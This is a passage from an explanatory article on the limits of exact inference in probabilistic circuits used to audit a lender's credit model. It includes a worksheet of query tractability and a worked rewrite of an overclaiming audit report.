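An autoregressive network, which predicts each variable from the ones before it, shows why. Such a network can draw n variables as fair coins and set one more variable to 1 exactly when the coins satisfy a formula, because Barceló and colleagues prove that neural networks of modest size can evaluate any such formula. The probability that the last variable is 1 is the share of assignments that satisfy the formula, which is 6/8 for the two-clause example. Computing this marginal is therefore #P-hard in general. A circuit for the same distribution would compute the marginal in one pass,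 but no fast method can build that circuit for every formula unless counting solutions is easy.

The circuit also has this advantage on some hard questions. If someone proposes a profile as the most common among defaulters, two passes through the circuit compute that profile's exact probability, whereas computing it with the autoregressive network can require an intractable sum.

### A worksheet for audit questions

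Many audit questions need more than a few marginals. Finding a worst case means maximizing over all records. Finding the best explanation often means maximizing over some variables after summing out others, or searching for the smallest set of reasons. Comparing two models usually involves products or logarithms of circuits. A guarantee for every subgroup requires searching all of them, and fast marginals check only one candidate at a time in such a search.

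All circuits in the worksheet are smooth. The first three columns add one property at a time. For a question about a single circuit, "compatible" means compatible with itself (structured-decomposable). The last column assumes only decomposability and Q-determinism, where Q leaves out at least one variable. "Hard" means hard to answer exactly in the worst case, and "unknown" marks an open problem.

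| Audit question | Decomposable | Also deterministic | Also compatible | Q-deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is default in a named group? | tractable | tractable | tractable | tractable |
| What is the most probable complete record? | hard | tractable | tractable | hard |
| What is the most common combination of the attributes Q? | hard | hard | hard | tractable |
| How uncertain is the model about a whole record (entropy)? | hard | tractable | tractable | hard |
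| What is the KL divergence between two models? | hard | hard | tractable | hard |
| What is their total variation distance? | hard | hard | hard | hard |
| What is their average-cost Wasserstein distance, for yes-or-no variables? | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| What is the smallest change that reverses a decision? (Q: the features) | hard | hard | hard | tractable |
| How likely is a decision to survive further facts? (Q: those facts) | hard | hard | hard | tractable |
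| What would an intervention change? (Q: treatment and adjustment variables) | hard | hard | hard | tractable if also structured-decomposable |
| Does learning a sensitive attribute ever change a prediction by more than δ? (Q: the decision) | hard | hard | hard | hard |

KL divergence remains hard to compute for deterministic circuits that are not compatible. Suppose p is the circuit β from the proof about products, divided by its total, and q takes one value where γ is nonzero and another elsewhere. The average of log q over p then gives the number of satisfying assignments.

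Calling the smallest-change question "hard" assumes that the model has variables that are not in the applicant's record. Adding a hidden label for the violated clause makes the classifier above deterministic. The classifier is also compatible, because all its components are fully factorised. The question is still hard because the decision depends on a sum over the label.

Finding the fewest feature changes that reverse a decision becomes tractable if no variables are hidden and the circuit's approval and refusal halves are deterministic, compatible and nonzero on the same records. A recursion over pairs of nodes can then store the highest ratio of approval to refusal for each number of changed features. If the circuit is Q-deterministic for the features, each record leads to a single node that determines the decision, and one upward pass can find the fewest changes needed to reach a node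 with the opposite decision.

### What defenders of circuits can reply

Hardness results concern the worst case, and exact solvers have answered most of the marginal MAP problems that researchers tried on learned circuits. Restricting a question can also make it manageable. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are only 166,750 ways to change one to three of them, so a program can test them all, but allowing up to ten changes raises the number to about 19 trillion.

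*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) analyses such restrictions through parameterized complexity, the study of whether a problem becomes easy when one quantity is small. For decision sets (collections of if-then rules), it proves that finding a set of changes that reverses a decision stays hard even when the number of changes is small. A circuit can imitate a decision set with one component per rule, so the running time of any general method probably has the number of changes in its exponent.

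Before a run, "we can inspect this model" is a prediction. Even a finished run supports a statement about only one query on one circuit.

Developers can also choose a structure to suit a known question, as the last column of the worksheet shows. But this conflicts with the hope of answering unforeseen questions. It can also make the circuit larger or its fit worse, and two questions may need incompatible structures. In one complicated causal problem, Wang and Kwiatkowska found suitable conditions for computing the effects of a single treatment fixed in advance, but not of all treatments at once. They also treat the hardness of backdoor adjustment as a barrier to reading circuits as causal models, because even a circuit with a valid causal reading might not give causal answers efficiently.

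The comparison with neural networks is a fair reply when the alternative is a neural network and the question is a marginal. It doesn't help when the question is hard on both models. The lender might instead have used a small decision tree, where it is easy to find the smallest change that reverses a decision.

### Exact answers from unreadable nodes

A person may be unable to say what a circuit's nodes stand for, even when every query has a fast exact answer. In *Explaining Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models*, Karanam, Mathur and colleagues (2021) argue that a sum-product network remains uninterpretable after it is converted into a Bayesian network with a hidden variable for each sum node.

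The method builds a separate tree that uses only observed variables. In one example, a network models whether students write, study and pass. One of its nodes treats the three as independent, but only for a certain group of records. Describing such a group exactly can take exponentially many parameters, so the method trains a classifier to predict which records belong to the group and keeps the most important features. Here it produces the label "not Write", which is readable but only approximates what the node represents.

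The method assigns records to components by following the largest weighted value at each sum node. This is unreliable when components overlap. In the three-component circuit, B and C each have a weight of 0.3 and contribute equally to the state (1,1). If ties go to B, B receives 57% of the records and C receives 3%. If ties go to C, the shares are reversed. Either way, a reader of the resulting tree would think that one of two equally weighted components hardly mattered.

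The components may not reflect anything in the population. Splitting the three-component circuit on X1 gave a circuit with two components and the same distribution. Every query has the same answer on both circuits, so no data about applicants could show whether there are really two groups or three. The split circuit is easier to read because its components are named X1=0 and X1=1. An auditor should check whether each sum node branches on a recorded variable like this before accepting a description of what a node means.

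### Rewriting an audit statement

Consider an invented audit of a lender's circuit. It has 60 yes-or-no variables, namely the repayment outcome, 40 attributes from the application form and 19 from other records. The circuit is smooth and structured-decomposable, and last year's circuit follows the same vtree. Neither is deterministic. The audit report concludes:

> Because the model is a probabilistic circuit, its inferences are exact and every aspect of its behaviour is open to inspection.

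It bases this on four findings, which the auditor can check against the worksheet.

The report gives a default rate of 12.4% for self-employed applicants. This is a ratio of two marginals, so it is exact for the circuit.

It also describes the most common profile among defaulters. To find this profile, the team ran max-product on complete records and kept the 40 application attributes. That method isn't suited to non-deterministic circuits or marginal MAP questions, so the team should use a marginal MAP solver instead.

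The report then gives a KL divergence of 0.004 from last year's model. The formula the team used requires deterministic circuits, so the auditor should discard the number. Sampling instead gives a total variation distance of 0.03, accurate to within 0.01 with 99% confidence.

Finally, the team searched for discrimination patterns with a score above 0.1, found none, and concluded in its report that the model treats all groups fairly. But the search ran out of time before exploring every branch, and the upper bound on pattern scores in the unexplored branches was 0.45. The team can conclude only that none of the patterns it examined scored above 0.1.

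No single sentence can replace the general conclusion, because each finding relies on a different property and method. For the profile of defaulters, suppose the pruning solver also stops before finishing. The report could then say:

> We searched for the most common combination of the 40 application attributes among applicants who default, summing out the 19 other variables. Because the circuit is smooth and decomposable, we can compute the probability of any combination exactly. The circuit is not Q-deterministic for these attributes, so we used a pruning solver and stopped it after one hour. The best combination it found has a probability of 1.2%, and no combination has a probability above 1.9%.

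A reader can now calculate that, according to the circuit, the reported profile is at least 63% as common as the most common profile, although the two might differ in many attributes. If a longer run lowered the upper bound to 1.2%, the report could call its profile the most common one.

The team should also compare the profile with real applicants. If the circuit is accurate, about 60 of 5,000 defaulters held back from training will match the profile. If only 20 do, the circuit describes defaulters badly, and closing the gap between the bounds would not fix that.
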